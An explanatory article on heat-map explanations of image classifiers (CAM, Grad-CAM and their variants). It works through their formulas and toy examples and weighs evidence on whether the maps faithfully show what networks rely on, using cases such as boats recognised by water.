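# Post-hoc explanations of image classifiers: CAM, Grad-CAM and concept segmentation, and whether they show what a network uses

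## What a visual explanation of a trained network claims

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label such as "boat" or "horse". Most image classifiers are now neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from reading those weights why a photograph received its label. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour computed after training, without changing the model. For image networks, it is usually a picture laid over the photograph. A heat map colours image regions by the importance that an explanation method assigns them. A concept mask marks the pixels where a concept appears. A concept is any property that people can name, such as an object part, a material, a colour or a texture.

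*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contrasts post-hoc explanation with ante-hoc explanation, in which people can follow the model itself, as they can a decision tree. Concept bottleneck models, which predict a class from named concepts, are also ante-hoc. A post-hoc method leaves the model unchanged and produces a separate explanation, which can misdescribe the model.

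### From a photograph to a class score

A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, normally three per pixel for red, green and blue. CAM and Grad-CAM, the best-known heat-map methods, were designed for convolutional networks. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, each a small block of weights that often spans only 3 × 3 positions. The layer slides each filter across the grid, and at every position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. A function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces negative results with zero. The grid of values that one filter produces for an image is called a feature map. A high value in the map means that the pattern the filter responds to is present at about that place in the image. Filters in the next layer run over all of these feature maps together, so later patterns are combinations of earlier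 ones. Pooling layers in between shrink the grids, for instance by keeping the largest value in each 2 × 2 block.

Sliding and pooling both roughly preserve position, since neither moves anything from one side of the image to the other. In VGG-16, which many of the early experiments used, the last convolutional layer gives a 14 × 14 grid for a photograph 224 pixels wide, so each cell corresponds to a block 16 pixels wide. This correspondence is loose because every filter also takes in a cell's neighbours, which already contain information from their own neighbours in the layer before. By the last convolutional layer, a single cell depends on a patch 196 pixels across, so a high value in a cell on a boat's waterline may be due as much to the hull as to the sea.

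After the convolutional layers, VGG-16 has fully connected layers, in which each unit combines values from every position, so the spatial grid is lost. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) chose the last convolutional layer because it is deep enough for filters to respond to things like object parts and is the last point at which values still correspond to positions in the image.

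The network ends in one number per class, the class score or logit, written $S_c$ for class $c$. A final step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_{j} \exp S_{j}}$$

Explanation methods mostly use a class's score rather than its probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) explained why in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Lowering the scores of other classes is enough to raise a class's probability, so a map computed from the probability of "boat" could highlight a region simply because that region lowers the score for "aeroplane".

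### What a gradient measures

Suppose the score were a plain weighted sum of pixel values, $S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$, where $I$ is the image written out as one long list of numbers. The weight on a pixel value would then be exactly the amount by which the score rises when that value goes up by one. A deep network's score is nothing like a weighted sum over the whole range of possible images, but close to any particular image $I_0$ it behaves almost like one. The weights of that local approximation are the gradient of the class score:

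$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Simonyan and colleagues turned this gradient into a heat map by taking, at each pixel, the largest absolute value across the three colour channels. This takes one backward pass through the network, as in training, but the weights stay fixed. Grad-CAM starts from the gradient with respect to a feature map instead of the pixels, which is the rate at which the class score changes with the value in each cell of that map.

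A gradient measures how small changes to the input would affect a network's output, but people easily mistake it for a measure of how much each pixel contributed to that output. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) shows the difference in networks trained to play the Atari game Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall. Gradient maps peaked beside the ball and not on it, because a ball there would most change the network's predictions. The same maps did not highlight the tunnel the networks had learned to dig through the wall. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead divides the output among the pixels so that the shares add up to it. Its maps did mark the tunnel, more strongly as training went on.

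Neither method was malfunctioning. Wang and colleagues point out that "importance" has no agreed mathematical definition. A prediction is a single number, and there are infinitely many ways to divide it among thousands of pixels. People usually think of importance causally, so that removing something important should make the score drop sharply. But removing part of a photograph also makes the photograph unnatural, and the score may drop because of that instead.

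### Three claims in one picture

A heat map for the class "boat" can seem to show three things at once. The first is where in the image the evidence that raised the boat score lies. The second is which concept is in that region, such as water. The third is that the network used what is there, which is a causal claim because it implies that changing the region's content would have changed the score.

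Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, call it a fundamental problem that heat maps show where a model detects something but not what it detects, since a person may see something quite different in the same spot. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in Grad-CAM. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM located the cat easily, but its map was too coarse to show why the network predicted "tiger cat" in particular. The stripes and pointed ears appeared only after they combined Grad-CAM with a finer-grained method.

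A person looking at a highlighted region can misname the cue the network used, as a case from Lapuschkin and colleagues shows. One of their networks recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the image borders, which the researchers had added by repeating edge pixels to make every photograph square. Around aeroplanes this padding was mostly a uniform blue, so a person who saw it highlighted would call it "sky". Changing the padding method strongly changed the network's output. The researchers had looked through heat maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the pattern, and found it only after an algorithm had sorted the maps into clusters.

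People readily supply the missing claims. In the user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw heat maps noticed the highlighted features and suggested that these mattered for the classification. The study also notes that a heat map cannot assign properties of the whole image, such as overall colour and image quality, to any one region, so viewers may give these properties too little weight.

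Concept methods start with a named concept, such as stripes. A researcher collects examples of it and looks for a pattern in a hidden layer that occurs with them. This addresses the second claim but leaves the third open.

### A boat on water

A network may correctly label a photograph of a boat at sea as "boat" while the heat map for that label is hottest over the water. The explanation method may have worked correctly, even though the result looks wrong, because the network may have relied on the water to choose the label.

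*Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) compared a deep convolutional network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of texture and passes the summary to a linear model. It used Pascal VOC, a standard collection of photographs covering 20 kinds of object. The two classifiers did about equally well on "boat", with average precision of 77% for the network and 71% for the Fisher vector model. However, their LRP maps highlighted the boat for the network and the water beneath it for the Fisher vector model. If the second map was right, the Fisher vector model ought to fail on boats out of water. Lapuschkin and colleagues later tested both classifiers on a photograph of a shipwreck on land. The outline of the wreck still counted towards "boat" in the network, but there was strong evidence against "boat" in the Fisher vector model, which classified the photograph as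 "aeroplane".

The shipwreck is only one example, and it comes from a Fisher vector model rather than a neural network. *Tell Me Where to Look* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger test on a convolutional network, also trained on Pascal VOC, whose Grad-CAM maps for "boat" highlighted the sea. The test used 50 photographs of boats without water and 50 of water without boats. The network was right on 42% of the first set and 30% of the second, so it reported a boat in 70% of the pictures that contained only water. Its overall accuracy was 36%. A network that relied only on the boat would score 100%, and one that relied only on the water would score zero, so 36%, which is below chance, suggests that the network relied more on the water than on the boat. The same network was right 83% of the time on the ordinary Pascal VOC validation images.

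The two deep networks had learned the same 20 classes from the same collection, but one seems to have relied on boats and the other largely on water. Some of the difference between the maps may come from the methods, since one was made with LRP and the other with Grad-CAM. The networks' answers on altered scenes, which don't depend on any map, also suggest that one relied on boats and the other largely on water. Nobody could have worked out which network did which by asking where a sensible person would look.

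### Plausible and faithful, encoded and used

An explanation is plausible if it looks right to a person, and faithful if it matches what the network used. The distinction comes from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also adopts their view that faithfulness is a matter of degree. It has to be, because a completely faithful explanation would, as Selvaraju and colleagues remark, be the entire description of the model, which nobody could take in. The map on the water was implausible but, as far as the tests go, faithful, so a neat map of the hull would have misled people about the same network despite looking right.

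Making a network's heat maps more plausible does not reliably change the network itself. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) placed small pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds, added misleading cues such as a coloured square in the corner, and trained networks with an extra penalty whenever their heat maps strayed from the clothing. On average, the measure of how much importance fell on the clothing rose by up to 14 percentage points, while accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points. In Li and colleagues' boat experiment, training with outlines of boats in 78 images raised accuracy on the awkward photographs from 36% to 84%. But that training also used copies of each image with the highlighted region erased, which changed the evidence the network received as well as its maps, so the gain cannot be credited to the maps alone.

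An explanation based on concepts can claim that a network encodes a concept or that it uses one. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) splits a network into two functions, $f = g \circ h$, where $h$ turns the image into the activations of some hidden layer and $g$ turns those activations into class scores. A concept is encoded if a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations, can recover it from $h(x)$, which depends on $h$. A concept is used if changing it inside the network would change the output, which depends on $g$, and the probe does not test $g$. Activations can hold information that no later step uses, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as "leftover" from earlier processing. For example, a network that recognizes ships by the water around them might well encode the hull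 without using it.

A model can use a region of an image in the same sense. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the Fisher vector model's maps for "horse" concentrated on the lower left corner of some photographs, where a small text tag credited the source. About a fifth of the horse pictures in Pascal VOC had such a tag. Cutting it out greatly weakened the Fisher vector model's "horse" decision but left the deep network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's classification from "car" to "horse".

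The tag is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the network is meant to recognise. Water is also a shortcut when the task is to recognise boats. The standard example, repeated in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026), is a network that is trained on pictures of cows in pastures and fails to recognise cows at the beach. Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem, because the test photographs usually come from the same source as the training photographs and contain the same correlation.

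### Measuring overlap, and testing the claim

Many comparisons of maps and masks rely on intersection over union (IoU), the area two masks share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If a boat's outline covers 3,000 pixels, the highlighted region covers 2,000, and they share 1,000, the intersection over union (IoU) is 1,000 / 4,000, or 0.25. Identical masks score 1 and masks that do not overlap score 0. A heat map has no edges, so calculating its IoU requires a cut-off. Li and colleagues kept pixels above 20% of the map's maximum, and a different cut-off would have given a different IoU.

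The meaning of the overlap score depends on which two masks are compared. Overlap between a concept mask computed from a hidden layer and one drawn by a person measures how well the layer encodes the concept's location. Overlap between a heat map and a person's outline of the object measures plausibility, and the faithful map on the water would score close to zero. High overlap is a poor guide to what a network relied on, but it is a sensible goal for someone who wants an easy way to find objects. Simonyan and colleagues also used their maps for this purpose, entering them in an object-localisation contest.

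Anyone who wants to rely on such a picture therefore has to produce the explanation, state what claim it supports, and then test that claim. For the boat, Grad-CAM produces a map that peaks on the water. This supports a claim about where "importance", as Grad-CAM computes it, is located for one image and one class. Showing that the network used the water requires photographs of boats without water and water without boats. The test must also be one that the explanation could fail, a condition that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* sets for any check of an explanation. Li and colleagues' photographs meet this condition, because the map on the water would have been wrong if the network had recognised the boats on dry land and rejected the empty sea.

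## Computing a heat map with CAM and Grad-CAM

Li and colleagues used Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) to compute the map that peaked on the sea in their boat experiment. Grad-CAM extends an earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM). CAM works on fewer networks but is easier to justify, because its map is an exact breakdown of the class score.

### Splitting a class score over the grid

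Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, designed CAM for networks that end in global average pooling followed by a linear layer. The pooling replaces each feature map of the last convolutional layer with the average of its values. For each class, the linear layer multiplies each average by a weight specific to that class and adds up the products.

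In their derivation, Zhou and colleagues wrote the pooling as a sum instead of an average, which only rescales the scores. They also set the linear layer's constant term to zero, since it had almost no effect on accuracy. Let $f_k(x,y)$ be the value of feature map $k$ at cell $(x,y)$, and let $w_k^c$ be the weight of that map for class $c$. The class score is then

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)$$

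The order of the additions makes no difference, so the two sums can change places:

$$S_c = \sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y), \qquad M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$$

$M_c$ is the class activation map. It has one value per cell, and the values add up to the class score.

Take a network with only two feature maps, each a 2 × 2 grid. Suppose that the first filter responds to hulls and the second to grass, and that the weights for "boat" are 1 and −0.5:

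$$f_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad f_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The network pools first. Each map sums to 4, so the score is 1 × 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2. CAM weights first and gets

$$M_{\text{boat}} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

which also sums to 2. The hull in the top left added 4 to the boat score, and the grass along the bottom took away 2. Under average pooling, the score and each cell's contribution would be a quarter as large, and the picture would look the same.

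CAM enlarges the map to the size of the photograph for display. Each class has its own weights, so the same feature maps produce a different map for each class. In one of Zhou and colleagues' photographs, the map for "dome" covered the rounded top of a building and the map for "palace" covered the flat part below.

CAM's breakdown of the score is exact, but it covers only the last step of the network. It divides the score among the cells of the final grid, and each cell depends on a large patch of the photograph. CAM does not show how the pixels in that patch produced the cell's value.

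### What CAM needs from a network

The two sums can change places only if a single linear layer is all that separates the pooling from the class score. Some of the most popular networks of 2015, such as VGG-16 and AlexNet, did not meet this condition because they ended in several fully connected layers with a ReLU between them. Zhou and colleagues therefore replaced the final layers of three networks with a new convolutional layer, global average pooling and a linear layer. They then trained the modified networks further on the 1.3 million training photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes.

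This cost some accuracy. The table gives the share of ImageNet validation photographs for which the network's top class was wrong.

| Network | Original error | Error after modification for CAM |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 31.2% | 33.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.9% | 35.0% |
| AlexNet | 42.6% | 51.1% |
| AlexNet, with two more convolutional layers added | 42.6% | 44.9% |

A loss of two or three points may be acceptable to someone who wants a network that can also locate objects. Retraining is a bigger problem for someone who wants to explain a network already in use, because the map describes the retrained network, which may rely on different features from the original.

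Zhou and colleagues mainly wanted to locate objects. They kept the part of the map above 20% of its maximum, drew a box around the largest connected piece, and compared that box with one drawn by a person. On ImageNet's test photographs, the modified GoogLeNet failed to give a correct class and box within five guesses 37.1% of the time. AlexNet, which was trained on boxes drawn by people, failed 34.2% of the time. The modified GoogLeNet's result is striking because it was trained without any boxes. It is evidence that the maps find objects, but not that they faithfully show what the network uses.

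Retraining is now often unnecessary, since many later classifiers already end in average pooling and one linear layer. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) applies the same identity to five pretrained ImageNet classifiers, including ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, without changing them. Applying the final layer to each cell separately gives each cell a score for every class, and the whole image's score for a class is the average of the cell scores for that class.

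Averaging can dilute the evidence from a small object. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, ResNet-50 classified only 7.2% correctly, but the right class had the highest score in at least one cell in 38.9% of the photographs. That is a lenient standard, but the gap suggests that some of the errors come from the pooling rather than the layers before it.

### Grad-CAM step by step

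Selvaraju and colleagues wanted a map for any convolutional network without retraining it. Such a network may have no single weight connecting a feature map to a class, so Grad-CAM estimates one from the gradient. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a class $c$ and a convolutional layer, and run the photograph through the network.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score $S_c$ with respect to every cell of every feature map in that layer.
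3. Average the gradient over the $Z$ cells of each feature map, which gives one weight per map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}$$

4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the maps together.
5. Apply ReLU, which sets negative cells to zero:

$$L_c(x,y) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c f_k(x,y)\Big)$$

6. Enlarge the result to the size of the photograph and lay it over the photograph in colour.

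This takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, so it is fast.

On a network that suits CAM, Grad-CAM gives the same map apart from the ReLU. With average pooling, the score is $S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)$, so raising any cell of map $k$ by one raises the score by $w_k^c/Z$. The gradient is the same in every cell, and averaging it changes nothing:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y}\frac{w_k^c}{Z} = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

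Grad-CAM's weights are therefore CAM's weights divided by the number of cells. This factor is the same for all feature maps, so rescaling the map for display removes it. The example with the hull and the grass used sum pooling, which doesn't introduce the factor. The gradients there are 1 and −0.5 in every cell, so step 4 gives CAM's map exactly.

This result covers only networks on which CAM would also work, so it does not justify Grad-CAM in general, although it is sometimes taken to. In VGG-16, the fully connected layers treat each position differently, so the gradient varies from cell to cell, and Grad-CAM loses this variation when it averages the gradient. The map's cells then don't necessarily add up to the class score, even before the ReLU, and Grad-CAM can mark regions that the network did not use.

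### Choosing the layer and the class

Grad-CAM can produce a map for any convolutional layer, and the maps differ between layers. Selvaraju and colleagues compared layers of AlexNet and VGG-16 on the class "tiger cat" and found that maps from earlier layers located the cat progressively less well. In a 200-layer residual network, maps from the last group of layers located the cat and the dog correctly, but maps from earlier groups, which have finer grids, did not. The researchers had expected this when they chose the last convolutional layer, which is a reasonable default. But the comparison judged maps by how well they located the animal, and a map from an earlier layer that locates it badly could still accurately show what that layer contributes.

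The user also chooses the class, which is usually the network's top class but can be any other. Selvaraju and colleagues examined VGG-16's mistakes by comparing the map for the wrong class with the map for the right one. The score can also come from any other output with a gradient, such as the probability of a caption. They asked a network that answers questions about pictures what colour a fire hydrant was, and computed a map for each of several answers. The map for "red" highlighted the lower part of the hydrant, and the map for "yellow" highlighted its cap.

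### What ReLU and normalisation hide

ReLU removes all evidence against the class. The boat map above becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the grass, which halved the boat score, now looks as irrelevant as the empty top right corner. A user who wants to see it can reverse the sign of the gradient in step 3, which Selvaraju and colleagues call a counterfactual explanation. This gives 1 in both bottom cells and zero elsewhere.

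Selvaraju and colleagues included ReLU so that the map would show only what counts in favour of the class. ReLU also improves localisation. Removing it raised the share of ImageNet photographs with a wrong class or box from 59.65% to 74.98%. But localisation is a doubtful way to choose between explanations. In the same experiments, replacing the gradients with their absolute values, which treats evidence against a class as evidence for it, lowered the error slightly, to 58.19%. Most ImageNet photographs contain one object, so a method can score well by marking that object whatever the class.

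Before display, software usually normalises the map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. A map that peaks at 4 and one that peaks at 0.04 then show the same bright red, although the class in the second map may have had hardly any support. Colours therefore cannot be compared between photographs, or between classes in one photograph.

The original values that normalisation discards can be informative. In a test on photographs with several objects, Selvaraju and colleagues computed maps for a network's five top classes and rejected a class if its map's maximum fell below a threshold, which they could not have done with normalised maps. They counted a success when the map peaked on an object of the right class, or when they correctly rejected an absent class. Grad-CAM succeeded 70.58% of the time, against 60.30% for a competing method.

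### Guided Grad-CAM

A 14 × 14 grid is too coarse to show stripes or whiskers. For finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues used guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient for every pixel but changes the backward pass. At each ReLU, it lets a gradient through only if both the gradient and the ReLU's input are positive. The result looks like a clean line drawing of the photograph. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map and multiplies it by this result pixel by pixel.

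Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the coarse Grad-CAM map by a detailed image from guided backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues report that guided backpropagation gives nearly the same image for "tiger cat" as for "boxer", the dog in the same photograph, so almost everything specific to the class must come from the coarse map. The product looks like a detailed explanation for one class, which is somewhat misleading. When it shows stripes, the coarse map has selected the cat's part of the photograph, and guided backpropagation has supplied whatever edges are there. The stripes may well have mattered for "tiger cat", but they would probably appear even if they had not.

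### The evidence in the original paper

Selvaraju and colleagues tested localisation on ImageNet with VGG-16. With one guess per photograph, the class or the bounding box was wrong 56.51% of the time for Grad-CAM, 57.20% for CAM and 61.12% for the plain gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues. With five guesses, CAM had a slightly lower error than Grad-CAM, at 45.14% against 46.41%.

These figures combine classification accuracy with box accuracy, because a wrong class counts as an error however good the box is. This put CAM at a disadvantage, since it had to run on the less accurate retrained network. Among the photographs each network classified correctly, CAM's box was right for about 64% and Grad-CAM's for about 62%. Grad-CAM's small lead with one guess therefore comes from keeping the original network, which is an advantage but doesn't show that its maps are better.

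They also ran two studies with workers recruited online. In one, 43 people saw visualisations of photographs containing two kinds of object and had to say which object each visualisation was for. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues explain in a shorter paper on the method that the workers chose between the two objects present, so guessing would be right about half the time.

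The other study tested whether explanations help people recognise the better of two networks. VGG-16 was more accurate than AlexNet on Pascal VOC, but the researchers used only photographs that both had labelled correctly. They showed 54 people a visualisation from each network and asked which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to 2 where positive scores meant that VGG-16 seemed more reliable. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation, so people could pick the better network without seeing either network make a mistake. However, this shows only that the better network's visualisations looked more plausible, and the study compared only one pair of networks. A network that relied on a shortcut might also win such a comparison if the shortcut lay in a plausible-looking region.

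Only one of these experiments directly concerns faithfulness. Selvaraju and colleagues compared heat maps with occlusion maps, which are made by covering one patch at a time across the whole photograph, rerunning the network and recording how far the class score falls. They measured the rank correlation between the two kinds of map on 2,510 Pascal VOC photographs. A rank correlation is 1 if two maps rank the regions in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Grad-CAM reached 0.254 and Guided Grad-CAM 0.261, compared with 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation.

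The Grad-CAM paper concludes that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the earlier methods. The ranking of the methods supports this, but Grad-CAM's correlation with occlusion is weak, at 0.254, and anyone who used its order of importance to predict the results of occlusion would often be wrong. Occlusion may account for some of the disagreement, since covering a patch makes a photograph unnatural and the result depends on the size of the patch. Even so, the paper used agreement with occlusion as its standard for faithfulness, and none of the methods came close to meeting it.

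### Doctors and nurses

The paper's most persuasive case is a classifier whose fault the maps helped to find. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 photographs from an image search for each word. The network did well on held-out photographs from the same search but reached only 82% accuracy at test time. Grad-CAM maps were strongest on faces and hairstyles, and several errors were female doctors labelled "nurse" and male nurses labelled "doctor".

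In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of photographs per class the same. The retrained network reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set, and in the published examples its maps now highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

The maps alone did not establish that the network used gender. They marked a region, and people supplied the interpretation, which could have been wrong, as "sky" was for the padding around aeroplanes. If the network relied on gender, its errors should fall on women doctors and male nurses, the training photographs should be unbalanced, and balancing them should help. All three predictions were correct, which makes the case convincing. Someone could have checked the balance of the photographs without a heat map, but the maps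 gave the researchers a reason to look.

### A cat that the network calls an airliner

In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues altered the photograph of the cat and the dog with faint noise designed to make VGG-16 misclassify it. The network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "tiger cat" a probability of about $6.5 \times 10^{-17}$. The Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" still accurately highlighted the cat.

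They present this as robustness to adversarial noise, and for finding cats it is. As an explanation of the network's answer, the map is useless, because the answer was "airliner". Softmax makes the ratio of two probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores:

$$\frac{P_{\text{airliner}}}{P_{\text{cat}}} = \exp(S_{\text{airliner}} - S_{\text{cat}})$$

A probability of $6.5 \times 10^{-17}$ means that the airliner score was about 37 higher than the cat score, but the cat score itself need not have been low. Grad-CAM for "tiger cat" uses only the cat score and its gradient, so the airliner score cannot affect the map. Even if the cat score were low, normalisation would hide this.

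The same problem arises without any noise. Add a second class, "ship", to the worked example, with weights 1 and 0. Its score is 4, so it beats "boat", which scored 2. After the ReLU, both classes have the same Grad-CAM map, with a 4 on the hull and zeros elsewhere. The hull cannot explain why the network chose "ship", since it added 4 to both scores. Subtracting the boat map from the ship map before the ReLU gives

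$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

which sums to 2, exactly the gap between the scores. The choice depended entirely on the grass, which neither heat map shows.

*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) describes this as the difference between asking "Why P?", which Grad-CAM addresses, and "Why P, rather than Q?". *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this difference matters for real classifiers that distinguish similar species. The blue grosbeak and the grandala are both blue birds that differ mainly in wing colour. On a photograph of a grosbeak, the maps for the two species were almost identical and covered the body, because a blue body raises both scores.

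Finer-CAM takes the gradient of a difference between scores, $S_c - \gamma S_d$, where $d$ is a similar class and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. Gradients of sums are sums of gradients, so the new weights are simply

$$\alpha_k^{c,d} = \alpha_k^c - \gamma\,\alpha_k^d$$

With $\gamma = 0$ this is ordinary Grad-CAM. Zhang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.6 and averaged the weights over the three most similar classes. On the grosbeak, the map moved to the wings. To test the method more widely, they covered the 5% of pixels with the highest values and measured how much more probability the right class lost than its closest rival. On a collection of 525 bird species, the difference was 0.192 for Finer-CAM and 0.174 for Grad-CAM. The gain is modest but appeared on all three collections of bird and car images in their main comparison.

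Starting from the probability instead of the score also brings in the other classes. By the rules of calculus, the gradient of $P_c$ is

$$\nabla P_c = P_c\Big(\nabla S_c - \sum_j P_j \nabla S_j\Big)$$

so it compares class $c$ with an average over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) reimplemented a method based on this idea, with some corrections, and found that it does explain why a network preferred one class to others. Simonyan and colleagues had avoided probabilities because a region might stand out only by lowering a rival's score. For someone who asks why the rival lost, that region is part of the answer.

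### Vision transformers

Many current image models are vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps. A vision transformer cuts the photograph into square patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of several hundred numbers. Each layer then uses attention to update every token with information from the others. The standard design also includes a class token, which corresponds to no patch, and computes the class scores from the final version of that token alone.

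To apply Grad-CAM, people usually treat each position in the token's list of numbers as if it were a feature map. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network* (2025) gives a typical recipe. Let $A_{ik}$ be the $k$-th number of patch token $i$ in the last block of the network, with $N$ patches in total and the class token left out. Then

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ik}}, \qquad L_c(i) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A_{ik}\Big)$$

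Arranging the $N$ results in the original order of the patches gives a grid, which the software enlarges as before.

For a vision transformer, the formula looks the same as for a convolutional network, but it leaves many more choices open. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six places in each transformer layer from which the activations could be taken, and the weights can come from the gradients of either the patch tokens or the class token. Together with the choice of layer, this gives well over 100 plausible versions of Grad-CAM for one standard network. The paper computes these for a photograph of a terrier that the network had classified correctly. Some maps marked the dog, some marked its surroundings, and some looked almost like a negative of the expected map.

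Using the last layer, as is advised for convolutional networks, can fail completely in a vision transformer. If the class scores depend only on the class token, changing a patch token after the last round of attention doesn't affect them, so the patch tokens' gradients are zero. Wall and colleagues found that such maps came out nearly blank and that middle layers often gave better-looking ones. A researcher who tries several layers and keeps the best-looking map is selecting for plausibility, and readers who see only the final map cannot tell.

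Attention also weakens the link between a token and its place in the photograph. Two of Karjauv's five classifiers, Swin and MaxViT, have attention layers. Both end in average pooling, so the CAM identity holds exactly for them. In 89% of ImageNet photographs for Swin and 90% for MaxViT, at least one cell outside the object's box had the correct class as its top class. When Karjauv covered the object, these shares fell to 36% and 38%, while ResNet-50's fell only from 35% to 29%. The numbers are approximate because covering an object makes the photograph unnatural, but attention had probably copied evidence about the object into background cells. A correctly computed map of these networks can therefore show a bright background even though the evidence came from the object.

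### How people use these maps now

Wall and colleagues also examined 175 papers, from major computer-vision and machine-learning venues, that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. Of these, 58% cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. Only 26 papers, or 15%, justified their adaptation or explicitly relied on an earlier one. For most of the rest, a reader cannot tell which of the many possible maps the paper shows.

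Of these papers, 77% used the maps only as illustrations, and another 13% built them into a larger system, for example to propose where an object is before another model outlines it. The second use is easier to defend because researchers can test whether the maps find the objects. About 31% of the papers dealt with vision-language models, which process pictures and text together. For these models, a map might show which patches raised the match between a photograph and the word "dog", and it can change with the chosen word as well as with the layer.

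The chest X-ray study computes Grad-CAM maps for both convolutional networks and transformers to compare how they respond to diagnostically relevant regions. Grad-CAM has to be adapted to the transformers' tokens, so a difference between the maps may come from that adaptation instead of from the networks.

Researchers who mainly want faithfulness have been moving to methods that change the photograph and run the network again. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* that gradient and activation maps take little computation but do not directly measure how regions affect the output. Their methods search for the set of regions that best preserves the network's output when everything else is hidden. They report the best results so far on tests that add or remove regions, both for ResNet-101 and for newer models that combine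 images and text. Their comparison on image classifiers included plain gradient maps but not Grad-CAM. The search also takes far more computation than Grad-CAM. A simple version that ranks 64 regions one at a time runs the network about 2,000 times for one photograph, while Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

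## When a heat map marks regions the network did not use

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, the average of the gradient over the map's cells. If later layers treat those cells differently from one another, the heat map can highlight a region that contributed nothing to the class score.

### What averaging does to two cells

Take a network with one feature map of two cells, left and right, and a linear layer with a separate weight for each cell. The filter responds equally in both places, so the activations are (3, 3). The weights for the class are (2, 0), which gives

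$$S = 2 \times 3 + 0 \times 3 = 6$$

The whole score comes from the left cell. The right cell could take any value and the score would still be 6. In a linear layer the gradients are the weights, here 2 and 0. Grad-CAM averages them to get 1, multiplies the feature map by that average and returns (3, 3), so the right cell looks as important as the left. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives (6, 0), which is correct.

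If the right weight is −1 instead, the score falls to 3 because the right cell counts against the class. The average weight is 0.5, so Grad-CAM returns (1.5, 1.5), which wrongly marks the right cell as evidence for the class. Multiplying cell by cell gives (6, −3) and keeps the sign.

The same fault can also make the map omit a region the network did use. If the right weight is −3, the average weight is −0.5 and Grad-CAM computes (−1.5, −1.5). ReLU sets both values to zero, so the map is blank even though the left cell adds 6 to the class score.

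Before the ReLU, Grad-CAM's two values add up to the correct score in all three cases (6, 3 and −3). A correct total therefore doesn't show that the evidence is in the right place on the map.

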